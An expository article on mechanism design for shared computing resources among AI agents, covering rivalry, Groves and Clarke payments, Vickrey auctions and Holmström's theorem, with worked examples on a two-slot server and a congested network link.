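# Mechanism design for rival shared resources in multi-agent AI systems

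## What makes a shared resource rival, and what can a designer change?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that develops rules for who gets what and who pays what in a group whose members each pursue their own ends. The designer aims for rules under which the members' self-interested choices produce a good result for the group. Much of the early theory dealt with auctions and public works, but designers of AI systems face the same problem when several agents, meaning programs that pursue goals with some independence, share a server, a network link or an energy supply. These resources are rival, which means that one agent's use leaves less for the others or gives them worse service, such as longer waits.

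### Rivalry and exclusion

Economists classify goods by rivalry and by excludability, which is whether somebody can keep users out, say by requiring a fee or a password. *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture (2009), describes how this classification developed. In 1954, Paul Samuelson divided goods into private goods, which are rival and excludable, and public goods, which are neither. In 1965, James Buchanan added club goods, which are excludable but not rival. In 1977, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater basins, which are rival but hard to keep users out of. They also treated each property as ranging from low to high rather than as present or absent.

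The resources that AI agents share fit in the same grid. The entries below are illustrations; Ostrom's own examples are lakes, weather forecasts, theatres and clothing.

| | Hard to keep users out | Easy to keep users out |
|---|---|---|
| **Little rivalry** | Public good: a published model file | Club good: a paid API at a quiet hour |
| **Strong rivalry** | Common-pool resource: a busy open endpoint without limits | Private good: time on a full GPU queue |

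A model file holds the numbers set by training an AI model. Once a developer publishes it, anyone can copy it without taking anything from those who already have a copy. An API is an interface through which programs send requests to a model on somebody else's machines. A paid API is excludable because its provider can refuse callers without a key or without credit. An endpoint is a network address at which a server accepts requests. If its operator requires no key and sets no limit, every caller can take computing time from the others. An open endpoint is open mostly because somebody configured it that way, unlike an ocean fishery, where the ocean itself makes it hard to keep boats out.

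Rivalry is a matter of degree. In a queue for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models, a new job starts at once without delaying others when half the chips are idle, but when all are busy, it pushes back the jobs behind it. Such a queue is congestible, meaning it is not rival at low load and becomes rival as load nears capacity. A paid API is congestible too.

In *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*, MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994) model congestion on the early commercial internet. Their list of congestible resources still applies: the switching capacity of routers, bandwidth, and the disks and processors of popular servers. They define a resource's load as Y = X/K, where X is its total use and K its capacity. Each user cares about its own use and about delay, which grows with Y. If use and capacity both double, Y and the delay stay the same. Rivalry therefore depends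 on demand relative to capacity, and the same machine can be rival on Monday morning and effectively non-rival on Sunday night. They caution that average load determines delay only under certain traffic conditions, since peaks and variability can also matter. A queue that is half empty over the day may still be rival in the hour when a hundred agents submit their jobs together.

One of their examples, an ftp server (a machine from which users download files), shows how easy it is to misplace a good in the table. A published model file is a public good, but the server that distributes it is congestible.

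An operator can change where a resource sits in this table. Adding chips reduces rivalry, at least until demand catches up, but chips cost money and few operators will buy enough for every peak. Requiring a key and limiting each caller's use makes an open endpoint excludable without adding capacity. Neither step determines who should be served when demand exceeds capacity. MacKie-Mason and Varian note that many servers of their day rejected additional users when the load was too high. This is easy to do, but it turns away whoever comes last, however valuable their job is.

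### A server with two slots

In a small example, a server can run two jobs an hour, and five agents, A to E, each have one job for the coming hour. The server is rival because it can't run all five jobs, whereas it could run every job if there were only one or two agents. The jobs are worth 10 to A, 8 to B, 6 to C, 3 to D and 1 to E, in the same unit as any payments, and a job that does not run is worth nothing. The best use of the server is to run A's and B's jobs, which are worth 18 together, and leave the other three out.

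An agent's valuation is how much each possible outcome is worth to it. C's valuation is 6 for every outcome in which its job runs and 0 for every other. On a link where delay matters, an agent's valuation would also fall as more agents used the link. Welfare is the sum of all agents' valuations of an outcome, before payments, so 18 is the highest welfare the server can give. Welfare does not measure fairness. C, D and E get nothing from the outcome with the highest welfare, and a designer who objects to that has to address it separately, for instance through fixed transfers of money.

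An externality is a gain or loss that an agent's action causes for others but not for the agent itself. An agent that occupies a slot keeps another job out but does not bear that job's loss. MacKie-Mason and Varian describe network users as weighing their own costs and benefits while ignoring the delay or exclusion they impose on others.

A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports or bids into an allocation and payments. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, sets out the order of events. Each agent learns its own private valuation and announces a valuation, true or not, to a central authority. The authority then applies a decision rule that everybody knows in advance and collects or hands out any payments.

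| Symbol | Meaning | On the two-slot server |
|---|---|---|
| a | an outcome | the set of jobs that run |
| vᵢ(a) | agent i's valuation of a | for C, 6 if its job runs and 0 if not |
| W(a) | welfare, the sum of vᵢ(a) over all agents | 18 if the jobs of A and B run |
| rᵢ | the valuation that agent i reports | for C, honest if it reports 6 |
| f(r) | the outcome that the mechanism picks, given all reports r | the two jobs that the operator admits |
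| pᵢ(r) | the charge to agent i; if negative, money that i receives | whatever the operator's rule demands |
| uᵢ = vᵢ(a) − pᵢ | agent i's net payoff | for C, 6 less its charge if its job runs |

*Local computation mechanism design* (2013) calls the form in the last line quasi-linear utility. This form assumes that money and outcomes trade off at a constant rate, so a job worth 6 is worth 6 however much its owner has already paid. Apt counts money received as positive, so his formulas have a plus sign where this one has a minus.

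To predict what agents will do under a given rule, theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Write sᵢ for the choice of agent i and s₋ᵢ for the choices of all the others. The choices form an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative sᵢ′,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ).

An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than another outcome would. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Apt generalises to any number n of players. His version can be read as a model of a shared resource that each agent either uses heavily or holds back from using. An agent gets k for every other agent that holds back, plus l if it uses the resource heavily itself, where l is positive but smaller than k(n − 1). Heavy use therefore gives an agent l more whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium all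 agents use the resource heavily. Each then gets l, although each would have got k(n − 1) if all had held back. With ten agents, k = 1 and l = 3, each gets 3 instead of 9.

Other games have several equilibria, or none unless the players randomise, so a designer who relies on equilibrium has to ask which one the agents will reach.

### When the agents serve different owners

A designer's options for dealing with a bad equilibrium depend on whether the agents are the designer's own. In *Distributed control and game design*, Paccagnan (2018) divides large systems into those with self-interested parts and those with cooperative parts, whose decision rules the designer writes. The same division applies throughout the study of shared resources.

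Suppose first that agents A to E belong to five companies and the server to a sixth. The server's operator cannot change the agents' goals. It can only choose which jobs to run and what to charge. The best outcome depends on all of the numbers 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1, but each is private to one company, so the operator has to ask for them.

The agents' answers are of little use unless the rule rewards honesty. If slots are free and go to the agents that report the highest values, each agent does best to report an enormous value, and the operator ends up ranking made-up numbers. Charging winners what they bid gives them a reason to bid below their true values instead. In an example of Apt's, three bidders value a single object at 18, 21 and 24. If the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, the third bidder gains nothing by bidding 24, but a bid of 22 still wins and leaves it 2 better off. The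 object still goes to the bidder who values it most. But a bidder who doesn't know the others' bids has to guess how far below its own value to bid, and if it bids too low, the object goes to someone who values it less.

*Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) treats this temptation to misreport as the main obstacle for a designer who wants to maximise welfare. The usual goal is a truthful mechanism, one in which an honest report is best for each agent whatever the others report. In symbols, for every possible report rᵢ and all reports r₋ᵢ of the others,

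vᵢ(f(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ).

Truthfulness is a stronger requirement than equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each choice is best given what the others actually choose, and Apt's basic model assumes that players know the game and know one another to be rational. Under a truthful mechanism, an agent doesn't need to predict how the others will behave, which is an advantage when they come from companies it has never dealt with. Groves payments, which charge an agent for the loss it causes others, achieve truthfulness in a wide class of problems.

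Payments can't make an agent report its value for a resource truthfully if the agent doesn't know that value. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey of problems in which agents care about several things at once, points out that it may be very hard or even impossible to express such preferences as a function, in which case agents can't report them truthfully. For example, a company that cares about the speed, cost and reliability of a job may not know what single number the job is worth to it.

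### When the designer builds the agents

Now suppose that one company owns the server and built all five agents. A newly built agent has no interests of its own in the matter, so the 10 for A's job is now its value to the company. The best outcome and its welfare of 18 stay the same, but the company can now choose each agent's goal.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) is the classic statement of this position. It considers large systems with little or no central control, in which each agent learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to raise a reward signal. The designer starts from a "world utility", a score for the behaviour of the whole system, and looks for private rewards that lead to a high score when each agent pursues its own. Wolpert and Tumer compare the designer with an anti-trust regulator, who has to add penalties to the motives that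 firms already have, whereas the designer can choose the agents' motives freely. They argue that this freedom removes the need for auctions or other devices that elicit honesty, since a false report is a threat only when it serves an interest that the designer did not choose.

The exemption holds only if the company chooses rewards that an agent cannot increase by misleading the system. If it rewards each of its five agents for getting its own job run, the agents become rivals, and one that has learned to maximise that reward will exaggerate as readily as an outsider's agent. Wolpert and Tumer also assume that the learning works and that the agents achieve high rewards.

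A company that controls everything should compute the best allocation and impose it when the problem is as small as five jobs and two slots. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) gives several reasons against doing this in larger systems: the agents may be spread out, privacy may restrict what they can share, and finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general. In the paper's model, each agent knows only about the resources open to it and chooses among them by following a reward that the designer wrote without knowing how many agents or resources there would be. The designer may therefore lack information, like the operator with five customers, but unlike that operator it controls the agents' motives. The paper also shows that giving every agent the system's objective as its reward does not yield the best guarantee for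 the worst equilibrium.

Their model assumes that the welfare from a resource depends on how many agents use it, not on which ones. On a shared link, for example, the total delay is the number of users times the delay each suffers. This assumption limits how well the model applies to the two-slot server, where welfare depends heavily on which two jobs run.

Both designers write a payoff rule, which fixes what each agent receives for each joint outcome. The operator with outside customers cannot change their valuations, so it adjusts their payoffs through payments, while the builder sets the payoffs directly as rewards. Some real systems have features of both cases. Wolpert and Tumer count road traffic among their design problems but concede that drivers bring relatively inflexible preferences with them. Similarly, a firm that sells agents writes the software, but its customers supply the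 goals and know what their jobs are worth. If those agents then compete for the firm's own server, the firm needs truthful reports as much as an operator that did not build the agents.

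## How do Groves payments work for scarce capacity?

The operator of the two-slot server wants to run the two most valuable jobs, but only the agents know what their jobs are worth. Groves payments give each agent a reason to report this honestly. They make an agent's net payoff rise and fall with the group's total welfare, so an agent whose false report lowers that welfare also lowers its own payoff. The economist Theodore Groves introduced these payments in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) as a way to pay managers in a large firm.

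### The rule and its proof

The operator treats the agents' reports as if they were true and picks the outcome f(r) with the highest reported welfare. It then charges each agent i

pᵢ(r) = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(f(r)).

The sum on the right is the welfare that the other agents report for the chosen outcome. The term hᵢ can be any function of only the other agents' reports. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) uses this form of the payment.

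To see why honesty is best, subtract the charge from the agent's true valuation of the outcome:

uᵢ = vᵢ(f(r)) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(f(r)) − hᵢ(r₋ᵢ).

Agent i cannot change the last term. It can affect the other two only through the outcome that the operator picks, so it wants the outcome a that maximises vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(a). If agent i reports vᵢ, the operator maximises exactly this sum. No other report can lead to an outcome with a higher sum, so agent i never gains by lying.

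The proof holds even if the other agents lie. Their lies may lead the operator to pick a poor outcome, but agent i still can't do better by lying. If everyone is honest, each agent's net payoff is total welfare minus an amount that it cannot change.

The choice of hᵢ does not affect this incentive, but it greatly affects how much money changes hands. Suppose the operator of the two-slot server sets hᵢ to zero for everyone. It runs A's and B's jobs and pays each agent the welfare of the others: 8 to A, 10 to B, and 18 each to C, D and E. Every agent ends up with 18 and has no reason to lie, but the operator has paid out 72 to allocate an hour of computing worth 18.

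### The Clarke payment on the two-slot server

The usual remedy comes from Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*. In modern notation, hᵢ is the highest welfare that the other agents could have reached without agent i, so that

pᵢ(r) = max over b of Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(f(r)).

This is the Clarke payment, which equals the welfare the others lose because agent i takes part. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) proposes charges of this kind for groups of learning AI agents, so that each agent pays for exactly the harm it causes the others.

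On the two-slot server, honest reports lead to the following charges.

| Agent | Value of its job | Others' best welfare without it | Others' welfare at the chosen outcome | Charge | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 (B and C run) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 16 (A and C run) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 18 (A and B run) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 18 (A and B run) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 18 (A and B run) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

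A and B each pay 6, the value of C's job, because C's job would run if either of them stayed away. The operator collects 12. C, D and E pay nothing because they displace nobody.

A's own report determines whether it gets a slot but not what it pays for one. If A reports 7 or 100 instead of 10, it still gets a slot and pays 6. If it reports less than 6, it loses the slot and a net payoff of 4. C could win a slot by reporting more than 8, but it would displace B's job and pay 8 for a slot worth only 6 to it.

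Charging each winner the next-highest value, so that A pays 8 and B pays 6, would not be truthful. A could report 7, drop to second place behind B and pay 6 instead of 8. Under the Clarke payment, A cannot lower its payment this way because it pays for C's job whether it ranks first or second.

Two further properties of the Clarke payment matter to an operator with outside customers. First, the payment is never negative, so the operator never has to pay an agent. This is because the other agents' total value at the chosen outcome cannot exceed their total value at the outcome that is best for them. Second, as Ng and colleagues note, an honest agent never loses by taking part if no outcome has a negative value for it. In the table, A and B pay less than their jobs are worth, and everyone else breaks even.

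### One slot, and agents that want several

If the server had only one slot, the operator would run A's job. Without A, the slot would go to B, whose job is worth 8, so A would pay 8. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed it in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961).

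In Apt's auction, three bidders value the item at 18, 21 and 24. Under the second-price rule, the third bidder pays 21 and gains 3 whether it bids 22 or 24, so it no longer benefits from bidding below its true value.

With k identical slots and agents with one job each, every winner pays the value of the best job left out, which is the (k + 1)th-highest value. The price is no longer the same for everyone if some agents want several slots. Suppose a sixth agent, F, came to the two-slot server with two jobs worth 12 each. Running both would displace B's job, worth 8, and A's job, worth 10, so F would pay 8 for its first slot and 10 for its second, a total of 18.

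Vickrey worked out a similar scheme for goods that can be bought in any quantity, such as bandwidth. Each buyer reports a demand curve, which shows how much it would buy at each price, and its payment depends on the other buyers' curves. When supply is fixed, a buyer's first units come from the others' least valuable uses and cost little, while later units cost more. A large buyer therefore pays less per unit on average than a small buyer in the same market, whose few units all displace uses worth close to the market price. Vickrey objected that this favours large firms and encourages small ones to merge. Groves also found a quantity discount in a special case where all of a firm's divisions have the same technology.

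### Service that slows as load rises

On the two-slot server, an agent either gets a slot or doesn't. On a congestible network link, many agents can send data at once, but each slows down the others. The same Groves rule applies to both. For the link, an outcome is a full list of how much each agent uses, and an agent's valuation of that list includes the delay that everyone's use causes that agent.

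Suppose three agents, L, M and N, share a link. L has two transfers, worth 20 and 12. M has one worth 14, and N has one worth 9. If x transfers run together, each takes x minutes, and every minute of a transfer costs its owner 2. The operator knows how delay depends on load, but only the agents know their values and costs per minute.

The table shows the best choice for each number of transfers.

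| Transfers that run | Minutes for each | Value of the transfers | Cost of waiting | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of L's | 1 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| One of L's, and M's | 2 | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| Both of L's, and M's | 3 | 46 | 18 | 28 |
| All four | 4 | 55 | 32 | 23 |

If access is free and unlimited, all four transfers run. N gains 1 by sending its data, since the transfer is worth 9 and taking four minutes reduces that by 8. But N also adds a minute to each of the other three transfers, which lowers the combined payoff of L and M by 6. Welfare is 23, but the operator could raise it to 28 by leaving N out.

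With honest reports, the operator runs L's two transfers and M's. It works out the Clarke payments as follows:

- **L pays 7.** Without L, the transfers of M and N would run together for two minutes each, for a net value of 10 to M and 5 to N. With L on the link, M's transfer takes three minutes and has a net value of 8, and N's doesn't run. L pays 2 for slowing M down and 5 for keeping N out.
- **M pays 4.** Without M, L's two transfers would take two minutes each instead of three. M adds one minute to each, and each minute costs L 2. N would stay out in either case, so M pays only for the slowdown.
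- **N pays nothing**, because its presence changes nothing for the others.

N could get onto the link by exaggerating. If it reported 15 instead of 9, the operator would run its transfer in place of L's less valuable one. L would lose 6, and N would have to pay that amount. After three minutes of waiting, the transfer would be worth only 3 to N, so N would lose 3 by lying.

The agents may still dislike the scheme. Under free access, L, M and N have net payoffs of 16, 6 and 1. With Clarke payments, they have 13, 4 and 0. Welfare is higher by 5, but the operator collects 11, so every agent is worse off unless it gets some of the money back. A badly designed rebate would spoil the incentive to be honest.

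### Are there other truthful rules?

Holmström (1979) proved in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* that, in many settings, any truthful mechanism that always maximises welfare must use Groves payments. In those settings, a designer who wants to avoid these payments has to give up either truthfulness or the guarantee of the best outcome.

The result depends on which valuations an agent could have. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had proved it earlier for the case in which an agent might have any valuation. Holmström showed that a much smaller set is enough, provided that it is "smoothly connected", meaning that any valuation in the set can change gradually into any other, in a differentiable way, without leaving the set. Convex sets meet this condition. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its valuations. The set is convex, for example, if a job on the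 two-slot server can have any value from zero upwards. Guo and colleagues confirm that Holmström's result covers auctions of identical units to bidders who want one each, as on that server.

The reason is easiest to see when an agent's valuation depends on a single number y, such as the value of its job. Suppose the agent reports m. Let F(m, y) be the welfare of the outcome the operator picks, calculated from the agent's true valuation and the others' reports. We can write any charge as g(m) minus the others' reported welfare, where g may also depend on the others' reports. The agent's net payoff is then F(m, y) − g(m).

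F(m, y) is highest at m = y because the mechanism maximises welfare, and F(m, y) − g(m) is also highest there because the mechanism is truthful. Where the derivatives exist, both expressions have zero slope in m at that point, so g′(y) = 0. This holds for every possible y, so g does not depend on the agent's report, and the charge is a Groves payment. Holmström's full proof also covers outcomes that change in jumps, as when an agent's report becomes just high enough to win a slot.

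Other payments become possible if the set of valuations has gaps. Suppose job values on the two-slot server had to be whole numbers, with ties going to the agent whose letter comes first. Given the other reports, A would win a slot by reporting 6 and lose by reporting 5. The operator could then charge A 5.50 instead of 6 without giving it a reason to lie. No possible value lies between 5 and 6, so A would still want a slot exactly when it should have one, and the same goes for B. This gives the designer little freedom, and even less when the possible values are closer together.

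Holmström regarded his result as bad news because a designer who wants both truthfulness and the highest welfare has to accept the drawbacks of Groves payments. The main one he mentions is that the payments need not sum to zero. A designer can avoid these drawbacks by giving up one of the two aims. For example, a fixed toll of 7 per slot gives agents no reason to lie, and with the present values it would serve A and B. But if three jobs were worth more than 7, the toll would not select the best two, and if only one were, a slot would go unused.

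The Groves theorem and Holmström's result both assume quasi-linear utility, which means that an extra unit of money is worth the same to an agent however much it has already paid. They also assume private values, which means that what one agent knows does not affect what an outcome is worth to another. This second assumption would fail if all five agents wanted to process the same dataset and only C had checked it for errors. C's knowledge would change what the other four should be willing to pay, and without it they could not report the right value even if they wanted to.

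*Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) presents a more general auction for such cases, which still reaches the best allocation if a single number can express each buyer's information. If the information has several dimensions, no auction is efficient in general.

### Where the rule came from, and what it says about rivalry

Vickrey's paper began with the economist Abba Lerner's proposal for a state agency that would correct markets with few buyers or sellers. Such an agency needs honest reports of supply and demand. Vickrey designed payments that would produce them but concluded that they would cost too much, because the agency would have to pay sellers more than it collected from buyers. He was more optimistic about selling a single object, where the second-price rule works, and he also considered sealed bids for several identical items. The server's operator avoids the agency's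 deficit because it owns the capacity and has no outside sellers to pay.

Clarke dealt with public goods, where people are tempted to understate a good's value to them to pay less. In his system, each person pays a fixed charge, which their own report cannot change, and a variable charge that depends on the demand others report. The fixed charge is based on the amount the group would provide if that person reported nothing. It is the same idea as the term hᵢ, although Clarke presented it with demand curves.

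Groves considered a firm whose head has to coordinate several independent units. Each unit's manager knows things that the head doesn't, and may gain by reporting them falsely. Groves proposed that each unit keep its own profit and also receive the expected profit of all the others, less a constant. He proved that honesty is then best for each manager as long as the others are honest. Groves and Martin Loeb later proved that when managers can report everything they know, honesty is best whatever the others do.

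In Groves's worked example, a central board divides a supply K of a scarce resource among n enterprises, and the amounts Kᵢ must satisfy K₁ + … + Kₙ ≤ K. Groves interpreted his payments as the price of the resource. The theorem therefore applied to rival goods from the beginning, and its proof does not require a good that everyone can enjoy at once. Apt likewise treats the auction of a single object and a decision to build a bridge as two applications of the same theorem.

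The proof requires a set of outcomes, each agent's valuation of every outcome, and an operator that finds the best one. Scarcity affects only which outcomes are in the set. For the two-slot server, the set contains every group of at most two jobs. For the link, it contains every combination of transfers, each with the delay it causes. For a public good such as a bridge, it contains only building and not building, because everyone shares the same result.

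## What goes wrong when a congestible resource is treated as a public good?

A designer who treats a shared server as a public good, like a bridge, asks the agents only whether to buy it and leaves open who will use it. Groves payments still make honest reporting the best strategy for each agent. But when the operator adds up the honest reports, the total value is more than the server can deliver.

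### The public-project mechanism

Suppose n agents have to decide whether to build something that costs c. In Apt's version of the problem, each agent reports what the project is worth to it. If the reports sum to at least c, the operator builds, and every agent pays an equal share, c/n. Otherwise nobody pays a share.

Equal cost shares alone give agents a reason to lie about how much they value the project. An agent that values it at more than c/n gains if it goes ahead, so it should report c, which guarantees this whatever the others report. An agent that values it at less than c/n should report zero.

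The Clarke payment, usually called the Clarke tax in this setting, removes this temptation. For each agent i, the operator compares the other agents' reported values with their combined share of the cost, (n − 1)c/n.

- If the operator builds and the others' values fall short of their part, agent i pays the shortfall.
- If the operator does not build and the others' values exceed their part, agent i pays the excess.
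- In all other cases, agent i pays no tax.

An agent therefore pays a tax only if its report changes the decision. As with every Groves payment, an agent does best by reporting its true value, whatever the others report. Green and Laffont show this in *Preferences for public goods* for a version that pays each agent the others' reported values, net of the cost per head, if the project goes ahead.

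Apt gives two examples with three agents and a cost of 30, so that each agent's share is 10.

| Values | Sum | Decision | Taxes | Net payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 and 25 | 38 | build | 0, 0 and 7 | −4, −3 and 8 |
| 4, 3 and 22 | 29 | do not build | 5, 6 and 0 | −5, −6 and 0 |

In the first case, the other two agents value the project at 13 but their share of the cost is 20, so the third agent pays the difference of 7. In the second case, two agents pay taxes although the group builds nothing. Apt notes that every truthful mechanism for this problem that needs no outside money has the same defect. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell proposes a variant in which nobody pays if nothing is produced, but its budget balances only as the population becomes large. Rebates do not help much either. Guo and colleagues proved that, with equal cost shares, any other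 Groves mechanism that avoids deficits and leaves the agents better off in total in some cases leaves them worse off in others.

### The miscounted server

Now suppose that agents A to E do not have the two-slot server yet, and that it would cost 15 for the hour in which each has a job to run. They use the public-project mechanism to decide whether to buy it. Their reported values of 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 sum to 28, which is more than 15, so they buy the server and pay 3 each. Without A, the other agents' values sum to 18, which is more than their 12 share of the cost, so A's report does not change the decision. The same holds for every other agent, so every tax is zero. The predicted gain is 28 - 15 = 13.

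When the hour begins, all five agents submit their jobs because access is open and there is no extra charge. If a lottery assigns the two slots, each job has a 2/5 chance of running.

| Agent | Value of its job | Predicted net payoff | Expected value with the lottery | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
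| E | 1 | −2 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Total | 28 | 13 | 11.2 | −3.8 |

The group paid 15 for an hour worth 28 × 2/5 = 11.2 on average, a net loss of 3.8. If the operator had rationed the slots and run only A's and B's jobs, the hour would have been worth 18 and the group would have gained 3. Buying the server was a good decision only with a rule for access, which the mechanism did not include.

If the server costs 20, each agent's share is 4 and the other four agents' shares total 16. The reports still sum to 28, so the group buys the server, and every tax is still zero. But the server is worth at most 18 to the group, so the group loses 2 even with the best rationing, and 8.80 with the lottery. In general, the mechanism buys the server at any cost up to 28, although it is worth buying only up to 18 with the best rationing and 11.20 with a lottery.

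If the agents foresee the crowding, each honestly reports 40% of its job's value, because that is what a lottery ticket is worth to it. These reports sum to 11.2, so the group refuses a server that costs 15. Refusing is right if the server would be run with a lottery, but the group gives up the 3 it could have gained with rationed slots.

These cases go wrong because the operator offered the agents too few outcomes, not because Groves's theorem fails. Suppose the operator instead lists "do not buy" and, for each of the ten possible pairs of jobs, "buy and run this pair". The best outcome is then to buy the server and run A's and B's jobs if the server costs 15, and not to buy it if it costs 20. Honest reports are still best for every agent. At a cost of 15, A and B would also each pay 6 for displacing C's job, as they do when the server already exists. The operator would still have to decide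 who pays the 15, since with equal shares C, D and E would each pay 3 for a server they don't use.

### Why the reports add up to too much

The public-project model assumes that everyone consumes the same amount. All users get the same bridge, although they may value it differently. The assumption fails on the server, where two agents get a slot each and three get nothing.

The model also adds values together regardless of load. Each of the five reports gives the correct value of one job if it runs, but only two of the jobs can run in the same hour. The same error occurs when a resource slows down under load instead of running out. On the network link that agents L, M and N share, each of the four transfers would take one minute alone. If each is valued as though it ran alone, the four are worth 47 in total after subtracting the value lost to waiting. When all four run at once, they are worth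 23, and the best use of the link is worth 28.

Lastly, the model has no price for use, which is sensible for a true public good. Norman (2002) studies public goods from which a provider can exclude people. He quotes the observation that one more family tuning in to a television programme costs nothing, so there seems to be no reason to keep any family out. He shows that in a large economy, a simple fixed fee comes close to the best way to provide such a good. The fee pays for the good and doesn't need to reduce crowding, because an extra viewer doesn't spoil the picture for anyone else.

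An extra user of the two-slot server makes the others worse off. If a sixth agent entered the lottery, each job's chance of running would fall from 2/5 to 1/3, and A to E would together lose about 1.87 in expected value. Because access is free, the newcomer sees no price that reflects this loss.

These assumptions all hold in an hour when only one or two agents have jobs, so a designer who tests a public-good rule then will find nothing wrong with it.

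### Clarke taxes in large groups

Clarke taxes per agent on public projects tend to shrink as more agents take part, which makes the public-good model attractive for large systems. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, claimed that even the total tax generally falls as the number of agents grows, because the chance that any one of them changes the decision approaches zero. Green et al., in *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem*, however, found that expected total transfers grow, but only with the square root of the population, so the amount per agent still shrinks.

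Both claims can be right, depending on how close the decision is. Suppose each agent's net value, meaning its value minus its share of the cost, is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the distribution's mean is clearly above or below zero, the sum of the net values grows in size in proportion to the number of agents, n. A single report soon becomes too small to change the decision, and the total tax falls towards zero. If the mean is exactly zero, the sum typically grows only in proportion to √n, so the chance that one report can change the decision falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Roughly √n agents then pay a tax, and the total tax grows at that rate.

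A small example shows how this differs from charges for slots. Five agents, A to E, are considering buying a cleaned dataset that all of them can use at once. The dataset costs 27 and is worth 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 to them, respectively. As identical groups of five are added, the cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, as Green and Laffont allow, so each agent's share of the cost stays at 5.40. For comparison, the same agents also compete for slots, with two slots for every five agents.

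| Number of agents | Total Clarke tax for the dataset | Total Clarke payments for slots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.20 | 12 |
| 10 | 6.40 | 24 |
| 15 | 4.80 | 36 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 48 |
| 25 | 0 | 60 |

The tax for the dataset rises briefly and then disappears, because the surplus of value over cost grows with each new group until no single agent's report can change the decision. If the cost stayed at 27, the tax would already be zero with ten agents. The charge for a slot stays at 6 however many groups there are, because every winner still displaces a job worth 6. If the operator kept only two slots as the number of agents grew, the charge would rise to 8 with ten agents and 10 with fifteen.

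Green et al. also discuss a method that works for public goods but not for slots. The operator runs the mechanism on a random sample of the population and uses the result to decide for everyone. The people outside the sample receive the payments, and the expected amount each receives becomes small if the sample grows no faster than the population. An operator can use a sample to estimate whether a dataset is worth its cost, but not to decide who should get a slot, since the most valuable job may belong to an agent outside the sample.

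### Sharing welfare in the commons game

A designer might give every agent a share of the group's welfare, rather than use reports and taxes, so that each cares somewhat about the others. A finite share is enough to solve a standard public goods problem, but no finite share fully solves the problem in a standard model of a rival resource.

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times total welfare W to each agent's own payoff uᵢ, so that agent i maximises uᵢ + αW. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. If no finite α achieves this, the selfishness level is infinite.

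In their public goods game, each of n agents has a budget b and contributes an amount sᵢ of it. The designer multiplies the sum of the contributions by a number m greater than 1 and divides the result equally, so that

uᵢ = b − sᵢ + (m/n) Σⱼ sⱼ.

An agent that contributes one more unit gets back m/n of it. It loses 1 − m/n if m is less than n, so each agent does best to contribute nothing and live off the others' contributions, which economists call free riding. But the same unit raises total welfare by m − 1, so welfare is highest when everyone contributes everything. With a share α of welfare, another unit changes agent i's payoff by

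−(1 − m/n) + α(m − 1).

This is at least zero if α is at least (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), and that threshold is the selfishness level. With five agents and contributions that double in value, it is 0.6. The threshold rises with the number of agents, though never above 1/(m − 1), and falls as m grows. Apt and Schäfer point out that experimental economists have observed the same two patterns in people's temptation to free-ride.

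Their commons game describes a resource that gets worse with use. Each agent chooses how much of it to use, sᵢ, between 0 and 1. If T is total use, agent i gets

uᵢ = sᵢ(1 − T),

or nothing if T exceeds 1. The factor 1 − T can stand for the speed of a shared link. Total welfare is T(1 − T), which is highest when the agents together use half of the capacity, however they divide that half.

With a share α of welfare, agent i maximises sᵢ(1 − T) + αT(1 − T). If it uses slightly more, this changes at the rate

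1 − T − sᵢ + α(1 − 2T).

At the best total use, T = 1/2, the term with α is zero and the rate is 1/2 − sᵢ, which is positive for every agent that uses less than half of the capacity. All agents' uses sum to one half, so at least one agent uses less than that and gains by using more. No finite α changes this, so the selfishness level is infinite.

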